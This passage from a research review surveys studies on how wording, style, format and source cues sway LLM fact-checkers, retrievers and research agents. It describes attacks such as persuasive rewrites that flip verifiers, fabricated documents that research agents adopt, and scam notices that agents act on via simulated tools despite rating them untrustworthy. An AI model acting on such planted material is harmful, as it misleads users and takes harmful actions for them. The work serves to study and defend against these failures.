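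The scores do not show which class that was, but it was probably the false articles. Most of the prompted models in these studies tend to accept news as true, and an earlier DeepSeek model missed about half of the false celebrity stories in the entertainment study below. If so, the sober style made the model accept 14 more false articles, but the tabloid style did not make it reject any true ones, so only the part of the proposed rule about sober style would apply to this model.

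On GossipCop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy fell by less than three points when the style was rewritten. But its original accuracy was only 60.2%, with about 98% of one class and 22% of the other classified correctly, so its verdicts had little room to change with style.

### When neutral prose counts against an article

The rule fails for some fine-tuned detectors. When Tahmasebi and colleagues gave every article a neutral tone, SheepDog's errors went in the opposite direction from those of the prompted models:

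| Neutral versions | PolitiFact: true accepted | PolitiFact: false flagged | GossipCop: true accepted | GossipCop: false flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 89% | 36% | 80% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 22% | 99% | 4% |
| SheepDog | 69% | 98% | 7% | 96% |

On GossipCop, SheepDog labeled 93% of the true articles false after they were rewritten in a neutral style. GossipCop's true articles include many from E! Online, so a detector trained on this dataset could have learned to associate lively prose with truth and flat prose with falsehood.

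This would also explain why fine-tuned detectors seem so robust on GossipCop in other tests. RoBERTa lost only three points there in the test by Wu and colleagues and at most about one in *MANTIS*. Both tests made true articles livelier and false ones flatter. If a detector has learned to associate lively prose with true articles, these rewrites fit that association, so a stable score would not show whether it relies on content. Researchers who test a fine-tuned detector should first check which style goes with which label in its training data.

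The effect of an emotional rewrite also depends on the emotion. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, had GPT-4o rewrite all test articles to express joy, anger, sadness or happiness. On PolitiFact, the accuracy of SheepDog, a fine-tuned detector, fell from 88.8% to 84.2% with anger, 79.9% with sadness, 76.1% with joy and 71.7% with happiness. Two other fine-tuned detectors also did worse with joy and happiness than with anger, which suggests that these detectors do not simply treat emotion as a sign of falsehood.

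Joy and happiness are nearly the same instruction, but their results differ by about four of the 90 articles, so smaller differences probably mean little. The happy versions may also have changed more than the tone, because it is hard to make a story about a political scandal happy without altering what it says, and the instruction to GPT-4o did not mention keeping the facts. On GossipCop, SheepDog's accuracy stayed within about a point of its original level for all four emotions.

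### Celebrity news and a rewrite that fixed little

The strongest evidence against a simple style explanation comes from more capable models. Lai tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on true articles from GossipCop, 1,421 of them entertainment news and 379 hard news, such as reports on court cases. Lai measured the *false-positive rate*, the share of true articles that a model labels false.

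| Model | Entertainment news | Hard news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly rejected true celebrity articles more often than other true articles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely rejected true articles of either kind, and the small difference between each model's two rejection rates could easily be chance. Some language models are therefore biased against entertainment news, but not every model picks up this bias from its training text.

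The comparison by itself can't separate subject from style, because the description of entertainment gossip that DeepSeek-V3.2 used to sort the articles covered both a focus on celebrities and an exaggerated, emotional manner. Lai therefore had 50 of the true entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news. If style had caused the higher flag rate, the rewritten stories should have been flagged about as rarely as real hard news.

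| Model | Flagged before | Flagged after | No longer flagged | Newly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Rewriting did not reduce the number of flagged articles for any model. GPT-5.2 gave the most informative result, flagging 32% of the rewritten stories (95% confidence interval 21% to 46%), compared with 12% of real hard news. This is evidence against the idea that a sober style would have brought its flagging rate down to that of hard news. It doesn't show that sober prose made GPT-5.2 more likely to flag a story, because only nine verdicts changed, seven to flagged and two to unflagged, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time by chance.

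The test of DeepSeek-V3.2 was too small to support a firm conclusion. Even if style explained all of the model's bias, the expected drop in flagged stories would be only from five to about two. Unstable labels and the details lost in rewriting make the result even less certain.

### Other reasons to distrust a celebrity story

Lai proposes two explanations that do not depend on style. First, models may treat claims about private life as impossible to verify. A report of a couple's separation usually relies on what friends and representatives say, whereas a report of a new law can be checked against public records. Second, models may find a story less credible simply because it is celebrity news.

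Lai looked for these patterns in the one-sentence reasons that GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave for 85 of their false positives. Of these reasons, 29 concerned only private life, 21 only the genre, 6 both, and 29 neither. These figures come from one person's reading of a convenience sample, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict.

Lai tested this more directly by varying the prompt. In one version, Lai told GPT-5.2 that celebrity events can often be verified through public records and official statements, and that it should not treat a story as unverifiable just because it was personal. If GPT-5.2's errors had come from assuming that personal stories were unverifiable, this reminder should have helped. It corrected only 2 of 33 false positives and made the model reject 8 true articles it had accepted before. In another version, Lai asked GPT-5.2 to identify the factual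 claims first and judge only those, which corrected none of the 33.

When a prompt described DeepSeek-V3.2 as a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, the model accepted 77 of 155 true stories that it had rejected under the ordinary prompt in the same session. Some of these verdicts might have changed even without the new prompt. The model did not become more lenient towards false celebrity stories, catching 54% of them, compared with 51% before. The articles were the same under both prompts, so neither their style nor their claims can explain the new verdicts. These results fit the idea that DeepSeek-V3.2 discounts celebrity news unless told to take it seriously. The same prompt corrected only 3 of GPT-5.2's 33 errors.

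A model that distrusts a genre judges an article by its subject instead of assessing its claims. This bias isn't a response to style as defined here, so the model could pass a rewriting test by giving the same verdict on sober and sensational versions of every story, without ever considering whether the story was true.

The low false-positive rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also ambiguous. They may come from knowledge of the events, since the stories were several years old by the time of the test, or from accepting nearly everything. Lai's results don't rule out the second explanation, because Lai measured how many false stories a model catches only for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are the newest proprietary models in the studies above, all of which were available by March 2026. Neither has yet been tested on false stories in sober prose and true ones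 in sensational prose in the same test.

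## Whether supplied evidence makes verdicts independent of wording

All the detectors in the news tests saw only the article, so they could use only what they remembered about the subject and how the article was written. A model that also receives results from cannabis oil trials can compare the claim with them, and the exclamation marks should no longer affect its verdict. In many fact-checking systems, a *retriever* searches for evidence and a *verifier* compares the claim with it.

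### Persuasive rewording with and without evidence

Leite and colleagues tested how much it helps to supply evidence on claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS, a similar dataset with longer claims and more evidence per claim. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite every claim with each of the 15 persuasion techniques (out of 23) that had passed their label check.

The researchers then fine-tuned three verifiers and tested each on the claim alone and on the claim with the correct evidence. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy, and the other two verifiers gave similar results. The "random" row averages over all 15 techniques, while the "worst" row uses whichever version of each claim misled the verifier most.

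| Version of the claim | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 94% | 64% | 89% |
| Informal rewrite | 78% | 90% | 63% | 88% |
| Random persuasion technique | 68% | 76% | 58% | 73% |
| Worst technique for each claim | 4% | 16% | 1% | 25% |

(RoBERTa could reach 81% on FEVER without evidence because the claims contain giveaway phrases.)

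Evidence improved accuracy in every row. But a random persuasion technique cost more accuracy with evidence than without it: 18 points against 13 on FEVER, and 17 against 7 on FEVEROUS. The reason becomes clear when the errors are split by type. These are the shares of correct verdicts that a random technique reversed:

| Error | Claim only | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted, FEVER | 31% | 7% |
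| False claim accepted, FEVEROUS | 32% | 4% |
| True claim rejected, FEVER | 22% | 39% |
| True claim rejected, FEVEROUS | 30% | 45% |

Supplying evidence made the verifier much harder to fool with false claims, but more likely to reject true claims that were worded persuasively. Some of those rejections are defensible. If a rewrite says that everyone is celebrating a song's success, the evidence may confirm the success but not the celebration. The verifier could only answer "true" or "false". The human annotators could also say that the evidence was insufficient, but they did so for 8% of the rewrites, which is too few to explain most of the rejections.

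Fine-tuning on FEVER doesn't explain the result either, because a Llama-3-8B model prompted without fine-tuning fell from 89% to 77% on FEVER with evidence.

The worst-case figures show what a persistent attacker might achieve, but they don't measure how strongly wording influences a typical verdict. With evidence, 76% of the false FEVER claims were accepted under the worst technique for each claim, compared with 7% under a random one. But 15 independent attempts with a 7% chance each would succeed at least once 66% of the time. In addition, about 10% of the rewrites changed the claim's original label. If those were spread independently, 79% of claims would have at least one faulty version among the 15, and choosing the most damaging version would tend to select a faulty one.

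### Emotional wording and vague wording

The techniques differed greatly in how well they worked once the verifier had evidence. The table gives the range within each class for false claims that the verifier came to accept. (A further class, oversimplification, dropped out because its techniques changed the label too often.)

| Class of technique | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
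|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness, repetition and loaded language | 27–73% | 4–38% | 3–15% |
| Slogans and phrases that shut down discussion | 3–74% | 1–7% | 1–18% |
| Appeals to popularity, authority, values or patriotism | 30–62% | 5–11% | 4–6% |
| Attacks on reputation | 12–31% | 1–4% | 1–3% |
| Distraction | 21–22% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

Loaded language is the technique closest to the sensational tone in the news tests. Supplying evidence cut its success rate in getting false claims accepted from 27% to 4% on FEVER and from 31% to 3% on FEVEROUS.

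Vagueness was the most successful technique on FEVER with evidence, at 38%, but a vaguer claim asserts less, so this is at least partly an effect of content. Repetition succeeded 25% of the time in the same setting. It is better evidence that form alone can matter, because it mostly adds words that the claim already contains. In one case, the evidence gave the number of *Hunger Games* films as four, and the verifier correctly rejected a claim that there were three, but it accepted the claim when a rewrite used the title three times.

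### Cautious wording and scientific claims

In SciClaimEval, a dataset by Wu, Ho and colleagues, a model has to check claims against a table or figure from a scientific paper. The dataset pairs each claim with the original image, which supports it, and with an altered image, which refutes it. The same claim therefore appears under both labels, so a model cannot infer the label from the claim's style.

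A language model rewrote the claims with five separate aims: to correct the grammar, improve the flow, match the style of a particular conference, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. In two further conditions, it inserted just one decorative or cautious word. Eleven open-weight vision-language models, which read both images and text, then judged each version ten times. Each model's share of "supported" answers served as its probability that the evidence supported the claim.

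Accuracy was mostly stable across rewrites. A claim counted as correct only if the model was right about both images. Of the 77 comparisons (11 models and seven kinds of rewrite), only five showed a statistically significant change in this paired accuracy, and four of those were falls. Some of the stability means little, because the weakest model, InternVL3-2B, got only 4% of the original pairs right, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Three of the four falls were in gemma-4-31B, one of the two most accurate models. Its paired accuracy fell from 61.0% to 55.7% with cautious wording.

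The probabilities changed more consistently. Cautious rewriting made all 11 models more likely to answer "supported", whether the image supported the claim or refuted it. These are the averages for gemma-4-31B:

| Probability of "supported" | Image supports the claim | Image refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.919 | 0.315 |
| Change with cautious wording | +0.019 | +0.078 |
| Cautious wording | 0.938 | 0.393 |

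Both probabilities rose with cautious wording, and the gap between them narrowed from 0.604 to 0.545. If cautious wording had helped the model interpret the evidence, the first probability would have risen and the second would have fallen.

The change is four times as large for refuted claims, partly because 0.919 leaves little room to rise. The changes in odds are similar. The odds of "supported" rose by about a third in the first column, from 11.3 to 15.1, and by about 40% in the second, from 0.46 to 0.65. Cautious wording seems to have pushed the model towards "supported" in general.

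The models usually gave the same answer about a claim in nearly all ten runs, so few verdicts changed. A shift of a few percentage points rarely moves such a claim across the 50% line, but it could change more verdicts on claims where a model's answers are more evenly split.

### When a hedge changes the claim

A model can be right to accept a hedged claim more readily, because a hedge can make the claim true in more cases. For example, one claim in the dataset says that 46.6% of a study's participants were primary school graduates, and its cautious version says "approximately 46.6%".

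Every result that makes the exact claim true also makes the approximate one true. A consistent judge must therefore give the approximate claim at least as high a probability, and the justified increase is:

P(approximate claim true) − P(exact claim true) = P(approximate claim true and exact claim false)

Suppose "approximately" allows an error of one percentage point. If the table clearly shows 46.9%, only the approximate claim is true, so adding the word justifies an increase in acceptance close to 1. If the table shows 60%, both versions are false and the justified increase is close to 0. We therefore need to know how far the table's figure is from the claimed figure before we can treat a rise in acceptance as evidence of bias.

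Hedges on conclusions are similar, since "X may cause Y" asserts less than "X causes Y". Rewriting often changes this kind of content by accident. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase scientific findings. Depending on the model, the level of certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the findings, and in 44% to 75% when the models rewrote them as *New York Times* reporting. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. A test that rewrites texts as news can therefore make a tentative claim firm even if every name and number stays the same.

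### Separating a justified shift from a stylistic one

Before their human check, Wu, Ho and colleagues set aside the rewrites whose hedges clearly affected the facts. Among the remaining rewrites, cautious wording still raised Qwen3-VL-8B's probability of "supported" by 0.055 for supported claims and 0.044 for refuted ones, compared with 0.062 and 0.045 for the full set.

Annotators thought that about 22% of the cautious rewrites they judged had changed the claim despite passing the filter. Those rewrites would need an average increase of 0.20 to explain the whole increase of 0.044 on refuted claims, but even the excluded rewrites, whose hedges did affect checkable details, averaged only 0.046. Some of the effect is therefore probably stylistic. In an extreme case, Qwen3-VL-8B never accepted a true claim about bacteria in its original wording, but accepted it in nine runs out of ten after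 a rewrite changed "indicated" to "suggested" and made a few other small changes.

A more direct test would use evidence that refutes both versions, such as a table showing 60% for the claim about graduates. Almost no increase would then be justified, so any substantial rise would come from the wording.

Researchers should also subtract the effect of rewriting itself. On refuted claims, the cautious rewrite raised gemma-4-31B's probability of "supported" by 0.078, but correcting the grammar alone raised it by 0.024, which leaves 0.054 for the cautious tone.

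Researchers could use Belem and colleagues' method to check whether certainty changed. They would give a language model the two texts in both orders, without labelling the original, and ask it to pick the one that states the main finding with more certainty. The model's choices correlated with the average human judgement at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. People often disagree about certainty, so some pairs will remain borderline.

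The models' response to hedging also depends on the task. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had three language models review whole scientific papers, and all three gave lower scores when hedges were added to confidently written versions. A general preference for cautious prose would have raised the scores. The task may matter because hedging makes a single claim easier to support but makes a paper's contribution look weaker.

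### How wording affects the search for evidence

In the tests above, the verifier always received the right evidence. A real system has to find it first, usually by using the claim as a search query. Leite and colleagues tested this retrieval step separately with BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares embeddings, and measured how much of the correct evidence appeared in the first five results.

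A random persuasion technique lowered that share by 16 to 17 percentage points for BM25 and by 8 to 12 for Contriever. Vague wording lowered it by far the most, by an average of 54 points for BM25 and 44 for Contriever, because it removes the names and details that identify the right page. Loaded language lowered it by only about 2 points for Contriever, which searches by embedding. Emotional wording therefore did little harm to embedding-based search or to the rejection of false claims, while vagueness harmed both.

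The wording of the documents matters too. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested embedding-based retrievers on pairs of documents that differed in one respect. The retrievers favoured documents that were short, had the relevant sentence at the start, repeated the name in the query, or spelled that name exactly as the query did.

The next test combined these features. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title and mentioned mixed reviews but didn't name the publisher. The other named Ubisoft in the middle of unrelated sentences about a Nigerian town. Given pairs like this, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models that received the documents the retrievers chose did 34% worse than with no documents at all. The test is deliberately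 artificial, but it shows that a sound verifier can fail because the search favored a document's form over its content.

### Which of two conflicting documents a model follows

When a search returns documents that disagree, the model has to choose between them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage arguing for "yes" and one for "no". They measured how often the models' answers agreed with each passage, then edited the passages and measured again.

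Adding scientific references or a more objective tone to a passage had little effect or made it less convincing to the models tested, which included LLaMA-2 and GPT-4. Adding a line that said the passage was about the question made it substantially more convincing, although the line supplied no evidence. Apparent relevance therefore affected the models' judgments much more than signs of careful writing did. These models are now old, and the edits to tone and references often changed the content as well.

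The newer study *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) avoids that problem by using tables instead of prose. It gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not know the answer. Both values were equally plausible. The models tended to follow a government source over a social media user.

Showing the social media user's table twice reversed this preference in every model and moved the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. When a single table named two different users as sources, the shift was only about 6 points. The models therefore seem to have responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

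Supplied evidence can also be false. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured belief in false claims on a five-point scale, with and without fabricated supporting evidence. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.57 with fabricated evidence, and to 3.91 after further rounds of revision made that evidence resemble credible journalism.

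The revisions also removed conflicts with widely known facts, so style alone may not explain the last increase. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to keep the fabricated facts the same and vary only how the evidence presents them.

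## How source and authority cues affect acceptance of false claims

People often give a model a document because they want help with it rather than a check of its accuracy. They may paste in a hospital letter, or let an agent (a model that can use tools) handle their messages. If a sentence in the text is false, whether the model accepts it or acts on it can depend on who seems to have written it.

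Omar, Sorin and colleagues studied the problem in medicine, in a paper that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. They ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and several models trained for medical use. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and over a million prompts.) A summary on HealthManagement.org, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, describes three sets of texts:

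- Real hospital discharge notes, to each of which two physicians had added one false recommendation.
- 140 posts containing health myths, which physicians picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums.
- Short invented case descriptions, or vignettes, that physicians had checked for realism.

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms".

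The neutral prompt told the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, and a false claim counted as accepted if the model failed to flag it. The models accepted nearly a third of the claims overall. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates for two of the sets, 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts. Acceptance was also low for the vignettes.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b accepted over 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were usually below 25%. The medical models did consistently worse than the general ones, according to a comment from *The Lancet* reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every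 prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

### Most rhetorical framings lowered acceptance

The researchers also presented each case with ten framings, each based on a logical fallacy. These three had the clearest effects across all the texts:

| Framing | What the prompt added | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to popularity | "The following statement is supported by many people" | Fell by almost 20 percentage points, to about one in eight |
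| Appeal to authority | "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms the following statement" | Rose |
| Slippery slope | A warning that ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences | Rose |

Most of the other framings lowered acceptance of false claims or made no significant difference. The effects also depended on the type of text. Appeals to authority raised acceptance in the discharge notes and the vignettes but made no material difference in the forum posts.

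The false claim stayed the same under every framing, so these results show that the surrounding words matter. Persuasive language may not generally persuade models, though, since they probably treated an appeal to popularity as a sign of misinformation.

Lower acceptance may not mean better judgement either, because all the test texts contained misinformation, so general suspicion would have looked like robustness.

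### The notes and the posts contained different claims

Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, concluded that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% seems to support this, and Dennstädt describes the false information in the notes and posts as the same or similar.

However, the topic and difficulty of the false claims changed along with the format. Physicians invented the claims in the discharge notes, while the claims in the forum posts were myths already in circulation. The invented advice to drink cold milk for a sore oesophagus sounds harmless and plausible, whereas the forum myths included inserting garlic into the rectum, which a model could reject in any format. Popular myths also attract public corrections, which the models may have read in training. A discharge note also surrounds the false claim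 with many sound statements, while a short post may contain little else.

A crossed experiment would fill in the missing cells of this table:

| | In a discharge note | In a forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' false recommendations | 46.1% accepted | Not tested |
| Myths from forums | Not tested | 8.9% accepted |
| True recommendations | Not tested | Not tested |

Researchers could test whether the claims or the format explain the gap by rewriting the physicians' false recommendations as forum posts. Models would still accept about 46% of them if the claims explain the gap, but only about 9% if the format does.

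True recommendations are needed to separate a model's trust in a format from its judgement of the content. For example, the researchers could pair the cold-milk advice with advice to avoid ibuprofen, which can make such bleeding worse. If a model accepted both true and false advice more often in notes than in posts, it would be trusting notes in general. The difference between how often it accepted true and false advice within one format would show how well it used content.

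Some extra trust in discharge notes is reasonable because most recommendations in real ones are sound. It becomes a mistake when a model can recognize a piece of advice as wrong, and would flag it in a post, but accepts it in a note.

### One false conclusion in four formats

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, came close to the crossed experiment. They tested research agents, which search the web, read what they find and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose one false conclusion and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write supporting documents in the form of scientific papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts. They then gave the agents access to these documents and measured how often the final report adopted the false conclusion.

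Six open-source configurations (two agent programs, each with three language models) never adopted it without the documents. A single document raised the average to 54.7%. The next table shows the effect of format when the agents had access to three documents:

| | Paper | Blog | News article | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-source configurations, average | 61.0% | 53.0% | 44.0% | 37.5% |
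| Gemini Deep Research | 54% | 41% | 34% | 28% |

The named institution also affected adoption. In the open-source configurations, adoption fell from 61.0% with a high-authority institution to 46.2% with a low-authority one. In Gemini Deep Research, it fell from 54% to 8%.

This is stronger evidence that format affects acceptance than the medical study provides, because the conclusion was the same in every format. But the effect can't be attributed to style alone. A fabricated paper can describe methods and results, while a short post can do little more than assert the conclusion, so the agents may have been responding to the additional (false) evidence. Formality alone doesn't explain the ranking of formats either, since blogs were more persuasive than news articles.

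*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) varies source and evidence separately for 12 health claims. The source ranges from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence ranges from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. A similar test could compare papers and posts that report the same invented results.

### Citations can make models reject true claims

The research agents were tested only on false conclusions. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on both true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They attached a real or invented citation to the claims and compared the models' error rates with those for the same kind of claim without a citation.

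An invented citation raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, it raised the error rate of three models and lowered that of three others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate fell by 6.5 points on false claims but rose by 15 points on true ones. If the test had included only false claims, citations would have seemed to make the model more careful, even though its overall accuracy fell.

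Some of the errors on true claims may be scoring mistakes. Another model judged the answers and couldn't check whether a cited source existed, so it may have penalised answers that rightly objected to an invented citation.

The prestige of the cited journal had almost no effect, whereas institutions did affect research agents. The institutions in the agent study probably differed more in apparent credibility than the journals did, since even a low-ranked journal has some credibility.

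### The same text under a different name

Researchers can isolate the effect of a source by changing only the named author of a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Four models rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Each condition named no author, attributed the statement to a human (unspecified, or from China, France or the United States), or attributed it to a language model.

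When the statements had no named author, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every pairing of models. When the researchers attributed them to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6 points on average, and by 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by 3. Mistral's fell by 4.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

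In one case, DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". It reasoned that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle. It seems to have judged whether the opinion suited the author rather than whether it was sound.

The wording was identical, so style can't explain these changes. But most of the statements were opinions with no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trusted name makes a model accept more falsehoods.

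*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested how a source's authority affects models' answers to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine by telling the models that someone had endorsed a particular answer. In one medical example, a first-year medical student's endorsement of the correct answer barely changed accuracy, while a board-certified physician's raised it by 38 percentage points. Endorsements of wrong answers also had more influence when they came from experts, and they made the models more confident in the wrong answer.

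### When a source should change a model's mind

An endorsement such as "a physician confirmed this" is a claim about the evidence, whereas a stylistic cue such as excited punctuation adds no facts. If the endorsement is true, the model should give it some weight, depending on how reliable the source is and how sure the model already was.

A model answering a question with ten possible answers might be 90% sure of answer A and spread the other 10% evenly over the rest. A source then picks answer B. If the source is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly, its choice multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.70 / (0.30/9), or 21. Those odds started at about 1 to 81, so A is still almost four times as likely as B. If the source is right 95% of the time, the multiplier is 171 and B becomes about twice as likely as A, so the model should switch, even if B turns out to be wrong.

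Newer models do respond to a source's apparent reliability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They gave the models multiple-choice questions the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference, so pleasing the user is unlikely to be the main reason.

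A low rate of acceptance can also mean that a model is stubborn. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong:

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Neither Claude Opus 5 nor Claude Sonnet 5 was good at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones, though Opus 5 looks far more resistant to misinformation. Opus 5 accepted 27% of suggestions on average, so it can have accepted at most 54% of the correct ones from trustworthy sources. Sonnet 5 accepted 98% on average, so it must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones.

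### Acting on a message the model distrusts

All these tests measure what a model says. Kanaan and colleagues also gave models simulated tools in their experiment with false notices, and the models often acted on notices they themselves had rated untrustworthy.

Harmful actions were much more common with some types of false notice than others. Gemini-3.6-Flash never complied with false requests for login details or payments, but it acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures, even though it rated their credibility at only 1.7 out of 7 on average. The four open-weight models acted on 93% to 99% of these notices. Going ahead may sometimes have been reasonable, because the user had asked for the action and a model can't check whether a fictional organisation has moved a meeting. Recognisable danger seems to have restrained the models more than low credibility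 did.

In four of the five models, higher ratings went with more frequent action, but lowering the ratings did little to reduce harmful action. When the researchers added scam cues such as spelling errors and excessive capitals, Qwen3-14B's average rating fell from 3.3 to 1.9, while its rate of harmful action stayed at 98%. Across the five models, notices with scam cues that a model had rated 1 or 2 still led to the harmful action 65% of the time.

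A test that recorded only verdicts would therefore have found that Qwen3-14B was sensitive to style and missed that its actions were not. It would also have overestimated how well the model's scepticism protected users. (The researchers didn't add scam cues to genuine notices, so the results don't show how often bad spelling would stop a legitimate action.)

Research agents also often accept false claims while writing a report, even when their underlying models can recognise the source documents as misleading if checking them is the whole task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had all classified as misleading. Three of those models also powered the agents, which adopted the false conclusions in 50% to 76% of reports when the documents looked like papers from high-authority institutions. Agents adopted the false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the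 misleading material arrived before the research began, and 85.5% of the time when it arrived just before the final writing.

A model may not follow the source it says is more credible. Schuster and colleagues asked 13 models which sources were more credible and tested which ones they followed when two tables conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of its behaviour.

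### What a warning prevents and what it costs

Kanaan and colleagues then added a short warning before the notice. In it, they told the model that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often used for fraud, and that it should check such claims through an independent official channel. Each false notice had a genuine counterpart, so they could also measure how often the warning stopped legitimate actions.

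| Model | Harmful actions, no warning | Harmful actions, with warning | Legitimate actions, no warning | Legitimate actions, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The researchers also tested an unrelated message to check that the effect didn't come just from adding text to the prompt. Compared with that message, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. Longer messages that added examples of misleading text worked no better.

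The warning made Gemma-2-27B more selective, reducing harmful actions by 20 points and legitimate ones by only 7. In Gemini-3.6-Flash, it reduced harmful actions by 22 points but legitimate ones by 41. If false and genuine notices were equally common, the warning would be worth using with Gemini-3.6-Flash only if a harmful action were at least about twice as bad as a missed legitimate one. If one notice in 20 were false, a harmful action would have to be at least about 35 times as bad.

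That could easily be true of a stolen password, but Gemini-3.6-Flash already refused all of those requests without the warning. The harmful actions that the warning prevented all involved schedules, locations and procedures. The simulated tools only let the model submit forms, make payments, send messages and update a calendar. The drawback might be smaller in practice if the model could also check a notice.

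## Scoring reliance on style and ruling out other explanations

To score the four-cell design, which crosses truth with style, researchers need the share of articles that the model calls false, or *flags*, in each cell:

| | Sober | Sensational |
|---|---|---|
| True articles | t₁ | t₂ |
| False articles | f₁ | f₂ |

Three numbers summarise this table:

Content effect = ½ [(f₁ − t₁) + (f₂ − t₂)]

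Style effect = ½ [(t₂ − t₁) + (f₂ − f₁)]

Interaction = (f₂ − t₂) − (f₁ − t₁)

The content effect is how much more often the model flags false articles than true ones, averaged over the two styles. The style effect is how much more often it flags sensational articles than sober ones, averaged over true and false articles. The interaction is zero if the model separates true from false equally well in both styles, and negative if it separates them less well in sensational articles.

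### Two models with the same accuracy

These two invented models show how the scores work:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True and sober, flagged | 10% | 15% |
| True and sensational, flagged | 40% | 85% |
| False and sober, flagged | 50% | 15% |
| False and sensational, flagged | 80% | 85% |
| **Content effect** | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Style effect** | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, natural pairing | 85% | 85% |
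| Accuracy, reversed pairing | 55% | 15% |

In the *natural pairing*, the true articles are sober and the false ones are sensational. Both models score 85% on it, although model B ignores the facts completely. Reversing the pairing, so that the true articles are sensational and the false ones are sober, reveals that model B ignores the facts.

With equal numbers of true and false articles, the two accuracies depend on the effects in a simple way:

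Natural accuracy = ½ (1 + content effect + style effect)

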